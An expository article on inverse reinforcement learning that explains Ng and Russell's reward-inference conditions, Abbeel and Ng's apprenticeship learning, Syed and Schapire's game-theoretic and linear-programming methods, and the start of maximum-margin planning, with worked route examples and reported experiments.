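# Inverse reinforcement learning by apprenticeship learning, maximum-margin planning and structured classification: how the approaches work and compare

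## Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out from an agent's behaviour which reward function it is trying to maximise. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In IRL, the learner observes behaviour, such as a person driving a car or flying a model helicopter, and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Russell (1998) posed the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, and Ng and Russell (2000) gave it its first formal treatment in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

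Several families of methods grew out of those two papers. Apprenticeship learning looks for behaviour that does as well as the expert's on everything the expert might care about. Maximum-margin planning adjusts the costs inside a planner until its routes agree with the demonstrated ones. Structured classification treats the expert's actions as labels and takes the reward from the classifier that predicts them. Probabilistic methods, which model the expert as noisy, later became the main alternative to these three. All of these methods face the problem, which Ng and Russell identified at the outset, that behaviour alone rarely determines the reward.

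### Why a reward can be harder to write than to demonstrate

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use highway driving to show why a reward function is hard to specify. A driver keeps a safe following distance, stays away from the kerb and far from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, and avoids changing lanes too often. A reward function must weight each of these, and Abbeel and Ng, though competent drivers, did not believe they could say what the weights should be. They remark that the true reward might be the driver's "personal happiness", but an algorithm needs that happiness as a function of the state of the road. In practice, engineers adjust the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right. Drawing on their work with robots and conversations with people in industry, Abbeel and Ng considered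 this a significant barrier to using reinforcement learning.

A hand-written reward can leave out parts of the task. For a car merging onto a freeway, Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a designer who gives +1 to any action that brings the two cars' speeds closer together near the merging point and −1 to any action that moves them further apart. This reward captures one aspect of a good merge but ignores how much room to leave in front or behind, so the designer has to add terms and balance them against each other.

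A learner can copy demonstrated actions directly, without inferring a reward, which is called behavioural cloning. The original case for inferring a reward was that it describes a task more compactly than a policy does and transfers better to new conditions. Arora and Doshi report Russell's argument that a small change in the environment, such as more noise in how actions turn out, can make a learned policy useless while the reward remains valid. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which connects the field to economics, also quotes a scientific motive, Ng and Russell's hope that reinforcement learning might serve as a model of human and animal learning. A biologist with that interest wants to know the reward for its own sake.

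### Markov decision processes and feature expectations

Most IRL methods describe the expert's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice. An MDP consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and usually a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The transition probabilities, or dynamics, give the chance of each next state, which depends only on the current state and the action taken. In the basic IRL problem, the learner knows every part of the MDP except the reward function.

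A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of actions, in each state. The value of a policy is the expected sum of rewards from following it, with a reward t steps from now multiplied by γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Planning and reinforcement learning algorithms solve the forward problem, which is to find the policy with the highest value for a given reward. The expert is the agent whose behaviour the learner observes, and the demonstrations are the recorded sequences of states and actions.

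An arbitrary reward function on a large set of states has far too many unknowns to infer from a few demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng therefore assume that the reward is linear in a small number k of features, which are measured properties of a state: whether the car has just hit something, say, or whether it is in the middle lane. Writing φ(s) for the list of features of state s and w for the reward weights,

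r(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s) = w · φ(s).

This assumption has a consequence on which much of the later work depends. Let s₀, s₁, s₂, … be the states that the agent visits under a policy π. Then

value of π = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ) ]

= E[ Σₜ γᵗ w · φ(sₜ) ]

= w · E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ]

= w · μ(π).

The second line substitutes the linear reward. The third moves w outside the expectation, which is valid because the weights are the same at every step. The remaining vector, μ(π), contains the policy's feature expectations, which are the expected discounted sums of each feature when the agent follows π. It does not involve the reward. A learner can compute it from the policy and the dynamics, or estimate the expert's feature expectations by averaging the discounted feature sums over the demonstrations.

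Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same value under every choice of weights, including the expert's unknown ones. However, the features must include everything the expert cares about. If a driver avoids a street because of its potholes and no feature records potholes, no choice of weights can represent that preference.

### Which rewards make a known policy optimal

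Ng and Russell began with an idealised case in which the learner knows the expert's whole policy and the dynamics, there are finitely many states, and the reward depends only on the state. The actions in each state are relabelled so that the expert's choice is always called a₁. P₁ is the matrix of transition probabilities under a₁, with one row per starting state, Pₐ is the matrix for another action a, and r is the vector of state rewards.

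The values v of the states under the expert's policy satisfy v = r + γP₁v, since each state is worth its own reward plus the discounted worth of what follows. Solving for v gives v = (I − γP₁)⁻¹r, where I is the identity matrix, and the inverse exists because γ is below 1. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when no single departure from it pays. In every state, then, the expert's action must lead to an expected next value at least as high as any other action does, which in matrix form is P₁v ≥ Pₐv, row by row. Substituting for v gives the theorem:

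(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every action a other than a₁.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker, 2025) sets out the derivation in these steps. The relabelling is only for convenience. *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states the result for any deterministic policy, and adds that the inequalities are strict exactly when the policy is the only optimal one.

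A case with two states makes the formula concrete. Suppose a robot can be in a corridor or at a charging dock, and from either place it can move to the other or stay put. The expert always heads for the dock and remains there. The dock is then worth r(dock)/(1 − γ), and the corridor is worth r(corridor) + γ r(dock)/(1 − γ). In both states the expert's action leads to the dock and the alternative leads to the corridor, so both rows of the inequality require the dock to be worth at least as much as the corridor. Subtracting one value from the other leaves

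r(dock) ≥ r(corridor).

Even the expert's complete policy shows only which of the two rewards is higher. Rewards of 1 and 0 fit the policy, as do 1 and 0.99, or −5 and −80.

A reward of zero in both states also satisfies the inequality. Setting r = 0 makes the left side zero in every MDP and for every policy, because all policies then earn the same return. Any constant reward works for the same reason, as Zhu and colleagues point out. Requiring the expert's policy to be the only optimal one rules out these cases but mostly doesn't solve the problem. Vaidyanath, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a walk-through of the 2000 paper, notes that rewards arbitrarily close to zero remain. Multiplying any acceptable reward by a tiny positive number preserves all the inequalities.

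Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, express the condition geometrically. There is one vector F for each state and each action the expert rejects there, and the theorem requires F · r ≥ 0 for every F. A suitable r exists when all the vectors lie on one side of some plane through the origin. If they lie strictly on one side, infinitely many rewards fit, even if rewards that differ only in scale are counted as one, and some of them make the expert's policy strictly best. If the vectors surround the origin, Komanduru and Honorio conclude that no nonzero reward works. This is slightly too strong, because constant rewards always work, but every reward that works in this case leaves all the actions tied.

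Near the borderline between these cases, a small error in estimating the dynamics from data can make a solvable problem unsolvable. Away from the borderline, Komanduru and Honorio prove that, for their variant of the method, on the order of n² log(nk)/β² samples are enough to find a reward that makes the expert's policy optimal under the true dynamics. Here n is the number of states, k is the number of actions, and β is the size of the gap between the expert's actions and the rest.

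### Ng and Russell's linear program

To choose among the rewards that fit, Ng and Russell added two preferences. The reward should separate the expert's action from the next-best action by as wide a margin as possible, and it should be small. In the notation above, with P₁(i) for row i of P₁, the learner solves

maximise Σᵢ minₐ [ (P₁(i) − Pₐ(i)) v ] − λ Σᵢ |rᵢ|

subject to the inequalities of the theorem and to −C ≤ rᵢ ≤ C for every state i. The minimum runs over the actions other than a₁, so each state contributes the lead of the expert's action over its closest competitor. The ceiling C is necessary because otherwise the learner could widen the margin without limit by scaling the reward up. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty on size, which tends to push the rewards of many states to exactly zero. Since v is a linear function of r, standard tricks turn the minimum and the absolute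 values into extra linear constraints. The whole problem is then a linear program, and solvers handle those efficiently.

For the robot, the objective becomes 2(r(dock) − r(corridor)) − λ(|r(dock)| + |r(corridor)|). When λ is below 2, each unit of reward at the dock or punishment in the corridor adds more to the margin than to the penalty, so the solution is C at the dock and −C in the corridor. When λ is above 2, the solution is zero everywhere. Such a threshold exists in general, and Zhu and colleagues derive a formula for it. They recommend searching for a λ just below the threshold, where the reward is as simple as it can be without being zero everywhere.

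Both preferences are heuristics, and Ng and Russell presented them as such. Nothing about the corridor suggests the robot's owner dislikes it as much as the program's result implies. The owner may be almost indifferent between the two places, and a preference for wide margins rules out that possibility before there is any data.

The expert's complete policy is also rarely available in practice. Ng and Russell's last algorithm needs only demonstrations, a linear reward, and the ability to simulate policies and solve the forward problem. It starts with the expert's estimated value and one random policy. A linear program finds reward weights under which the expert outscores that policy, and a forward solver finds the best policy for those weights. The next round compares the expert with all the policies found so far. If a policy outscores the expert, the difference counts double against the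 weights. Vaidyanath summarises the stopping rule as continuing until "satisfied", which doesn't specify what the user has obtained by then.

### A vehicle choosing between three routes

A small example lets us compare the methods. A vehicle has to cross a field by one of three routes. Route R follows the road for 6 cells, route M covers 3 cells of road and 2 of grass, and route G cuts straight across 3 cells of grass. Path planners usually work with cost, which is negative reward, and the expert's true costs are 1 per road cell and 3 per grass cell. The learner does not know these costs and sees only that the expert takes R.

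| Route | Road cells | Grass cells | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| R (expert) | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| M | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| G | 0 | 3 | 9 |

The features are the two cell counts. All the routes end after a few steps, so the counts need no discounting, and the feature expectations of the routes are simply (6, 0), (3, 2) and (0, 3). Let a be the cost of a road cell and b the cost of a grass cell, neither of them negative. Route R is at least as good as M when

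6a ≤ 3a + 2b, that is, b ≥ 1.5a,

and at least as good as G when

6a ≤ 3b, that is, b ≥ 2a.

If b is at least 2a, it is also at least 1.5a, so only the comparison with G matters. **R is best exactly when grass costs at least twice as much as road.** At exactly twice, R and G tie. The true ratio of 3 satisfies this condition, but so do ratios of 2.1 and 500, and so do zero costs for both surfaces.

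Route M is never the only best choice when costs are nonnegative. A vehicle that chose between R and G by coin toss would average 3 road cells and 1.5 grass cells, which is as much road as M and less grass.

Ng and Russell's method gives a definite answer here. The lead of R over its closest competitor is the smaller of 2b − 3a (against M) and 3b − 6a (against G). Any cost on road reduces both numbers and adds to the penalty, so the best choice is a = 0. The lead is then 2b, and for λ below 2 the program raises b to its upper bound. Road therefore has zero cost and grass has the highest cost allowed. This solution yields the expert's route on this map, but it would also send the vehicle along a thousand cells of road to avoid one cell of grass. Without the ban on negative costs, and with a small penalty, the program would make the cost of road negative, rewarding the vehicle for every road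 cell.

### Recovering the reward, matching performance, reproducing actions

Whether that answer counts as a success depends on what the learner was for, and the literature mixes three aims that can come apart.

Recovering the reward means finding the expert's actual trade-off, here a ratio of 3 between grass and road. Skalse and Abate (2024) observe in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this is crucial when the purpose is to understand someone's preferences, but not essential when the reward is only a tool for imitation. It is also the hardest aim to evaluate. Arora and Doshi warn against directly measuring the distance between the learned and true rewards, because doubling a reward or adding a constant to it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Other changes also preserve the optimal policy, including potential shaping, which adds a term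 built from a function of the state.

Matching the expert's performance means obtaining a policy whose value, under the expert's own reward, is close to the expert's. Abbeel and Ng aim for this, and they say that their algorithm may never recover the true reward. For the vehicle, it means finding a route with a true cost near 6. The learner need not take the same actions as the expert. If a clumsier expert had taken G, a learner that took M would have matched the true cost of 9 through a different sequence of cells. Arora and Doshi favour a measure of this kind, the difference in value between the true and the learned policy. The evaluator must know the true reward to calculate this difference, so the measure is restricted to test problems where somebody wrote the reward down in advance.

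Reproducing the expert's actions is the easiest aim to check, since the evaluator can calculate the percentage of states in which the learner and expert agree. This percentage can be misleading, because one wrong action in a critical state may ruin the task while barely lowering it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a finer measure, the divergence between the expert's and the learner's distributions over whole trajectories, and measures the error in the reward parameters separately.

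Zhu and colleagues report results for two of the aims from a single experiment. They ran Ng and Russell's program on a 16 by 16 grid, where each move had a 10% chance of going in a random direction, and gave it the optimal policy for a known reward. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one (1 would mean the same direction, and a random reward would score around 0). The optimal policy for the recovered reward agreed with the expert's in 94% of states. Neither figure measures how much true reward an agent would lose in the remaining 6% of states.

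On a fixed map, a learner that always takes the same actions as the expert performs equally well, even if it has inferred the wrong reward. The free-road solution chooses R, as the expert does, and attains the true cost of 6, but its trade-off between road and grass is badly wrong. The error affects behaviour on a different map, where the choice is between 10 cells of road and 3 of grass. An agent with the true costs crosses the grass at a cost of 9, while the learner with free road takes the road at a true cost of 10.

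## Apprenticeship learning: matching the expert's feature expectations

Abbeel and Ng aim only to match the expert's performance, so their algorithm uses its successive guesses at the reward weights just to generate policies. The expert only has to be trying to maximise a reward that is linear in known features, "without necessarily succeeding".

### Why close feature expectations mean close value

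The argument needs a fixed scale. Let every feature lie between 0 and 1, and let the absolute values of the true weights add up to at most 1, so that no state's reward is larger than 1 in size. Write μ_E for the expert's feature expectations, and suppose that the learner has a policy π whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of them. Then

|value of π − value of the expert| = |w · μ(π) − w · μ_E|

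= |w · (μ(π) − μ_E)|

≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖

≤ ε.

The double bars stand for Euclidean length. The third line follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. The fourth holds because a vector's length never exceeds the sum of the absolute values of its entries, which is at most 1 here.

The final bound does not depend on w, so a policy this close to μ_E has a value within ε of the expert's under every reward in the class. The learner therefore does not need to identify the true reward. With γ = 0.9, the largest possible value is 10, so an ε of 0.5 means a loss of at most 5% of that maximum.

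If the true reward is only roughly linear in the features, the guarantee weakens gradually. If the best linear fit is wrong by at most η in any state, the discounted errors change any policy's value by at most η/(1 − γ). The bound on how far the learner can fall short of the expert therefore grows by at most 2η/(1 − γ).

### The max-margin version

The learner now has to find a policy whose feature expectations are close to the expert's. Abbeel and Ng give two algorithms for this. The first resembles Ng and Russell's last method, which compared the expert with a growing list of policies, and it runs as follows.

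1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, under which the expert outscores every policy on the list by the widest margin t. That is, maximise t subject to w · μ_E ≥ w · μ(πⱼ) + t for every πⱼ on the list.
3. If t is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise solve the forward problem for the reward w · φ(s), add the resulting policy to the list, and return to step 2.

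The limit on the length of w makes step 2 a quadratic program, whereas Ng and Russell had a linear one. A support vector machine solves the same problem when it separates two groups of points with the widest possible gap. Here, one group contains only μ_E, the other contains the feature expectations of all the policies so far, and w is perpendicular to the separating plane. Step 4 then looks for a policy on the expert's side of the plane, and adding such policies to the list narrows the gap.

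The algorithm stops when t has fallen to ε. At that point, no reward in the class separates the expert from the whole list by more than ε, so whatever the true weights are, some policy on the list comes within ε of the expert. Which policy that is depends on the true weights, which the learner doesn't know.

A designer can watch the policies and pick one that looks acceptable, or mix them. To mix two policies, the agent flips a biased coin once, at the start, and follows the chosen policy to the end. If the coin picks π₁ with probability λ, the feature expectations of the mixture are λμ(π₁) + (1 − λ)μ(π₂), a point on the straight line between μ(π₁) and μ(π₂). With more policies, mixing can reach every point in the convex hull of their feature expectations, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. A second quadratic program finds the point in the hull closest to μ_E, which is at most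 ε away. Carathéodory's theorem implies that the mixture never needs more than k + 1 policies, where k is the number of features.

### The projection version

The second algorithm needs no quadratic program during the search. It keeps a single point μ̄, the feature expectations of the current mixture, and sets the reward weights to the difference that remains:

w = μ_E − μ̄.

Features that the expert collects more of than the mixture get positive weight, and features that the expert collects less of get negative weight. A forward solver finds the best policy π for this reward. The algorithm then moves μ̄ along the line towards μ(π) and stops at the point nearest to μ_E:

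new μ̄ = μ̄ + α(μ(π) − μ̄), with α = (μ(π) − μ̄) · (μ_E − μ̄) / ‖μ(π) − μ̄‖².

It repeats these steps until the distance from μ̄ to μ_E is at most ε.

The route example takes a single round. The expert drives route R, with feature expectations of 6 road cells and 0 grass cells, and the learner happens to start with route G, which has 0 and 3. The weights are

w = (6, 0) − (0, 3) = (6, −3).

Under this reward, R scores 6 × 6 = 36, M scores 3 × 6 − 2 × 3 = 12, and G scores −9. The forward solver picks R, the feature expectations match exactly, and the method stops. It has reproduced the expert's performance with a reward of 6 per road cell, although the true reward is −1. This error is harmless here because no route has more than 6 road cells, but it could lead to a very bad route on another map. The weights also depend on the starting route. Starting from M would have given (3, −2), and starting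 from R would have stopped the method immediately, before it learned any reward.

The learner must mix policies when no single policy matches the expert's feature expectations. Suppose the expert takes R on two trips out of three and G on the third, which averages 4 cells of road and 1 of grass. If the learner starts from G, the weights are (4, −2) and the solver again picks R. The step size is α = (6 × 4 + 3 × 2)/(6² + 3²) = 2/3, and μ̄ moves to (0, 3) + ⅔(6, −3) = (4, 1). The learner therefore recovers the expert's mixture, R with probability 2/3 and G with probability 1/3.

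Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, recognised this procedure as the Frank–Wolfe method, an old method of convex optimisation. The feature expectations that mixed policies can reach form a polytope, a flat-sided solid whose corners all belong to deterministic policies. There can be as many deterministic policies as the number of actions raised to the number of states, which is already over a million for 4 actions and 10 states, so computing the closest point of the polytope directly is infeasible. The Frank–Wolfe method instead repeatedly finds the corner furthest in the downhill direction and takes a step towards it. For the squared distance to μ_E, the downhill direction is μ_E − μ̄, which is the reward that Abbeel and Ng's method uses, so finding the corner is an ordinary forward problem.

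The connection also led to a faster algorithm. Policies that entered the mixture early can slow its progress later, and the plain method reduces their weight only gradually as it adds new policies. Zahavy and colleagues added "away steps", which take weight off such policies directly. The number of rounds then grows with log(1/ε), compared with 1/ε² in the known bounds for the plain method. The speed depends on a geometric property of the polytope that Zahavy and colleagues could not express in terms of the MDP, so a user cannot compute the bound in advance. On a 5 by 5 grid and a driving simulator, with ten runs each, the version with away steps clearly did better.

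### How many rounds and how many demonstrations

The proof that the search ends quickly is geometric, and a slightly simplified version of it is short. Let d be the current distance from μ̄ to μ_E. The forward solver returns the policy that reaches furthest in the direction of μ_E. The expert's own policy reaches a distance d in that direction, so the new policy reaches at least as far. It may also lie off to one side, but not by an unlimited amount. Each of the k feature expectations is between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so no two points are further apart than √k/(1 − γ). The cosine of the angle between the line to the new point and the line to μ_E is therefore at least d(1 − γ)/√k. By trigonometry, the nearest point to μ_E on the new line satisfies

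new distance ≤ d √(1 − d²(1 − γ)²/k).

As long as d is above ε, every round shrinks the distance by at least a fixed percentage. The max-margin version does no worse in a round, since it considers the whole convex hull of the policies so far and the line is only part of that. Abbeel and Ng conclude that both versions stop after a number of rounds of order

k/((1 − γ)²ε²) · log( k/((1 − γ)ε) ).

*Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards* (Syed, 2010) removes the logarithm with an even simpler algorithm. It weights all the policies so far equally and sets w to μ_E minus the average of their feature expectations. After T rounds, this average is within √k/((1 − γ)√T) of μ_E. The bound follows from tracking t² times the squared distance after t rounds. Each new policy adds at most k/(1 − γ)² to this quantity, because the remaining term in the expansion is never positive when the policy is optimal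 for the current w. The total after T rounds is therefore at most Tk/(1 − γ)², and dividing by T² and taking the square root gives the stated distance. The algorithm also avoids the final quadratic program that the projection method needs to find the best mixture.

These are worst-case figures. For 64 features and a distance of 1% of 1/(1 − γ), Syed's formula gives an upper limit of 640,000 rounds, while Abbeel and Ng's experiments used about 30.

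The learner must also estimate μ_E from the demonstrations. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that the average of m independent samples strays far from its expectation. Applied to each feature in turn, it shows that with probability at least 1 − δ the final policy comes within ε of the expert if

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ).

The number of states does not appear in this bound or in the bound on rounds. A larger state space makes each forward problem harder, but it doesn't require more demonstrations if the number of features stays the same. The constants are again pessimistic. With 64 features, an error of 10% of the largest possible value and 95% confidence, the bound is about 100,000 demonstrations.

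### The gridworld and driving experiments

Abbeel and Ng used grids of 128 by 128 cells to test how many demonstrations the method needs. They divided each grid into 64 square regions, with one feature per region to indicate whether the agent was inside it. About one region in ten had a positive reward of random size, and the rest had none. The agent could try to move in four directions, but 30% of the time it moved at random. The expert followed the optimal policy.

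When μ_E was known exactly, the max-margin and projection versions converged at similar speeds over 40 runs, with the projection version slightly faster. The main experiment varied the number of demonstrations from 1 to 100,000 and compared apprenticeship learning with three ways of copying actions. The first repeated the expert's action in any state that appeared in the demonstrations and acted at random elsewhere. The other two applied a single rule throughout each region. One chose each action as often as the expert did there, and the other always took the expert's most common action there.

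Apprenticeship learning approached the expert's performance after only a few demonstrations. Copying the expert's action in each state took far more, since it needed examples from nearly every cell. Rules that chose actions by region did better than state-by-state copying with few demonstrations, but they never reached the expert's level because a good policy takes different actions in different parts of a region. Specifying which regions had nonzero rewards further reduced the number of demonstrations that apprenticeship learning needed.

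The comparison somewhat favours apprenticeship learning, which had the exact dynamics and an exact solver. The methods that copied the expert used neither, and none was a strong baseline because none could generalise from one cell to similar cells elsewhere. Apprenticeship learning was also scored on the best policy in its final list, which a user without the true reward would have to identify by eye. The experiment still shows how much a learner can reduce its need for demonstrations when a few features determine the reward and it can plan for itself.

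The second experiment used a highway simulator. The learner's car travelled at 25 metres per second, faster than the other cars, and could steer into any of three lanes or drive off the road on either side. Fifteen features recorded the car's lane or off-road position and the distance to the nearest car in its lane. One author demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. "Nice" put avoiding collisions first, then driving in lanes further to the right. "Nasty" hit as many cars as possible. Two styles used the right lane, one leaving the road to avoid cars and the other driving beside the road and returning to hit them. The last stayed in the middle lane and ignored other traffic. For each style, the algorithm ran for 30 rounds and the researchers picked a policy by inspection.

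The learned policies resembled the demonstrations in every case. The table shows two of the features, as shares of driving time, with the reward weights that generated the chosen policy.

| Style | Collisions, driver / learned | Collision weight | Right lane, driver / learned | Right-lane weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0.000 / 0.000 | −0.077 | 0.60 / 0.60 | 0.032 |
| Nasty | 0.117 / 0.133 | 0.234 | 0.47 / 0.58 | 0.058 |
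| Right lane, nice | 0.000 / 0.000 | −0.106 | 0.71 / 0.74 | 0.093 |
| Right lane, nasty | 0.060 / 0.057 | 0.108 | 0.29 / 0.27 | 0.059 |
| Middle lane | 0.060 / 0.054 | 0.009 | 0.00 / 0.00 | −0.510 |

The signs of the weights mostly make sense. Collisions have negative weight for the two careful styles and positive weight for the two aggressive ones, and the weight is close to zero for the driver who ignored other cars.

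The finer detail in the weights is less trustworthy. The nice driver preferred the middle lane to the left one, but the weights for the two are almost identical, at 0.0078 and 0.0077. For the middle-lane driver, the right lane has a weight of −0.51 and the left lane only −0.28, though that style does not favor either one over the other. The difference probably comes from the policies that the algorithm happened to have tried by then. Abbeel and Ng claim only that the weights generally agree with intuition. They could not report how well the policies scored, because nobody had written down a true reward for any of the styles.

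*Apprenticeship learning for motion planning, with application to parking lot navigation* (Abbeel, Dolgov and colleagues, 2008) applied the approach to a robotic car in a parking lot, using a few demonstrated trajectories to set the trade-offs between cost terms.

### A game against the worst possible reward

A learner that matches the expert's feature expectations also inherits the expert's faults. Its value can't be much lower or higher than the expert's. Designers often know whether a feature is good or bad, and Syed and Schapire used this knowledge in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* to remove the upper limit.

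They first define the features so that more is always better. A collision feature, for example, is 1/2 when the car is clear of other cars and 0 when it touches one. The true weights are then all nonnegative, and they can be scaled to add up to 1. Next comes a game between two players. The apprentice chooses a policy, possibly a mixed one, and an imaginary opponent chooses the weights that make the apprentice look as bad as possible beside the expert. The apprentice's best guaranteed lead is

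v* = max over policies π of the min over weights w of [ w · μ(π) − w · μ_E ].

The value v* is never negative because, by von Neumann's minimax theorem, it is the same if the opponent chooses the weights first. The apprentice can then respond with the optimal policy for those weights, which is at least as good as the expert's. If v* is positive, the apprentice beats the expert on every feature by at least v*, because the opponent could have put all the weight on any one of them.

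Abbeel and Ng's problem is the same game with a less restricted opponent. Zahavy and colleagues show that if the opponent may choose any weights w of length at most 1, positive or negative, its best choice is to point w directly against the difference between the apprentice's and the expert's feature expectations. The apprentice's lead is then the negative of the distance between them, so it is at most zero and reaches zero only when they match exactly.

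Knowing the signs changes the answer on the route map when the expert is clumsy. Suppose the expert takes M, with 3 cells of road and 2 of grass, and the designer knows only that both surfaces are costly. Compared with M, route R uses 3 more road cells and 2 fewer grass cells, while G uses 3 fewer road cells and 1 more grass cell. An apprentice that takes R with probability p and G otherwise saves, on average,

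3 − 6p cells of road and 3p − 1 cells of grass.

The smaller of these two savings is largest at p = 4/9, where both equal 1/3. At this value, the apprentice uses less of each surface than the expert, so it does better whatever the two costs are. Under the true costs of 1 and 3, its average cost is 7.67, compared with the expert's 9.

The projection method would copy the clumsy expert. Starting from G, it first tries the weights (3, −1) and finds R. After the projection step, the remaining difference is (0.2, 0.4), which as a set of weights rewards the vehicle for driving on either surface. M is the best route under those weights, so the method chooses M, which has a true cost of 9. The sign restriction rules out such rewards.

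The gain comes entirely from the designer's knowledge, and it becomes a loss if that knowledge is wrong. If the vehicle is a mower that should drive on grass, the mixture of R and G does worse than M. When the expert takes R, the game yields no improvement and the apprentice also takes R, because both alternatives use more grass and the opponent can put all the weight on grass.

### Solving the game with multiplicative weights

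The game is too large to write out because the apprentice has one pure strategy for each deterministic policy. Syed and Schapire solve it with the multiplicative-weights algorithm, which needs only a forward solver. All features start with equal weight. In each round, the solver finds the best policy for the current weights, and the learner compares that policy's feature expectations with the expert's. It then multiplies each weight by a number below 1, smaller for features on which the policy did well, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. Features on which the apprentice lags therefore count more in the next round. At the end, the apprentice mixes all the policies in equal proportions.

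With the clumsy expert on the route map, equal weights give G the lowest weighted total. G uses more grass than M, so the weight on grass rises. Once the ratio of the grass weight to the road weight exceeds two to one, R has the lowest total and the ratio starts to fall. The ratio keeps oscillating around two to one, and over many rounds the share of R approaches 4/9.

The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. Increasing the features from 64 to 128 raises the bound by a sixth, but more than doubles Abbeel and Ng's bound. The bound on demonstrations also no longer has a factor of k, but this comes from a sharper analysis, which Syed and Schapire believe also applies to the projection method.

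An experiment in a driving simulator compared the projection method with multiplicative weights, using three features: speed, collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove fast and was indifferent to collisions, with 1.1 collisions per second. The projection method reproduced that rate exactly, while multiplicative weights cut it to 0.5 at the same speed. A second expert drove slowly and tried to do everything wrong, with 2.23 collisions and 8 off-road events per second. The projection method matched this behavior too. The car trained with multiplicative weights drove at medium speed, had no collisions and never left the road.

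The algorithm can also run without an expert. With μ_E set to zero, it looks for the policy with the best worst-case value. In the simulator, that policy also drove at medium speed with no collisions or off-road events, so on these measures the second expert's demonstrations added nothing to what the features already contained.

A designer who is unsure about a feature's sign can include both the feature and its negative. Syed proves that the apprentice must then match the expert exactly on that feature. Any surplus on one version would be a shortfall on the other. The opponent would put all the weight on the version with the shortfall, making the apprentice's lead negative and contradicting v* ≥ 0. If the designer includes both versions of every feature, the method reduces to pure imitation.

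The learned policy also depends on the units of the features. If the designer of the route example counted grass in half-cells, the best probability of taking R would change from 4/9 to 5/12, even though the terrain and the expert are the same. Adversarial imitation, a later family of methods, solves a similar game with neural networks in place of the linear reward and the table of policies.

All of this assumes known dynamics. For unknown dynamics, Syed and Schapire sketch a method that estimates them from the demonstrations and treats every action the expert seldom took as leading to a dead end. The number of demonstrations needed then grows at least as fast as the cube of the number of states, so it is no longer independent of the size of the state space.

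### One linear program and a single policy

Mixed policies are awkward in practice. The performance guarantee holds on average over the random choice of policy at the start. If the policies in the mixture differ widely, the agent's behaviour is hard to predict or describe. At least one policy in the mixture must meet the guarantee on its own, but the learner can't identify it without the true reward.

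Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, avoid the lottery by changing the unknowns. For each state s and action a, let x(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes a in s. These numbers, known as occupancy measures, must balance: the visits to a state equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted flow from other states,

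Σₐ x(s, a) = (chance of starting in s) + γ Σ x(s′, a′) · (chance that a′ leads from s′ to s),

where the last sum runs over all states s′ and actions a′. Any nonnegative numbers that satisfy these equations belong to an actual policy, which takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a)/Σₐ x(s, a). To turn a mixed policy into an ordinary one, the learner averages the visit counts of its components and then divides in this way. Averaging the action probabilities directly would give the wrong answer, because the component policies visit a given state at different rates.

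Feature expectations are linear in x, so the game can be solved as one linear program. The program maximises a number B subject to the balance equations and the condition that the policy's expectation for every feature exceeds the expert's by at least B. The largest possible B is v*. For the clumsy expert on the route map, the program directly gives the probabilities of starting towards the road (4/9) or straight across the grass (5/9).

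Syed and colleagues measured how long each method took to find a policy worth at least 95% of the expert's value. On a 128 by 128 grid with 64 regions, the linear program took 80 seconds and the faster version of multiplicative weights took 308. The gap widened with many features. On a 48 by 48 grid with a separate feature for every cell, the linear program took 11 seconds and multiplicative weights took 1,402 (or 1,128 for a variant that solves a linear program in every round).

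In those tests the expert was optimal. The ranking was different in the driving simulator, where the researchers built three experts, each the best possible on one feature and mediocre on the other two. They scored the learned policies under 10,000 randomly drawn sets of weights.

| Expert best at | Expert's average value | Linear program | Multiplicative weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 8.25 | 8.84 | 9.83 |
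| Avoiding collisions | 6.32 | 7.26 | 8.76 |
| Staying on the road | 7.49 | 8.12 | 9.74 |

Both methods beat all three experts, but multiplicative weights did so by a wider margin, even though the methods have the same theoretical guarantee. If an expert is perfect on one feature, no policy can beat the expert on that feature, so v* is zero. Then every policy that equals the expert on that feature and is no worse on the others solves the linear program, and the solver may return any of them. Syed later proved that, under certain conditions on the game, multiplicative weights settles on the solution that maximises the smallest lead over the expert on any feature, then the second smallest, and so on.

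## Maximum-margin planning: learning costs that make a planner reproduce the demonstrations

Many mobile robots divide navigation between two programs. One turns sensor readings into features of the terrain, such as slope, colour and vegetation, and the other plans the lowest-cost route across a map. An engineer has to decide how to convert the features of each patch of ground into a single cost. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, reports that in off-road navigation the code for this conversion needed more changes and more engineering effort than any other piece of code. Engineers had to retune it for a new sensor or a change to the planner.

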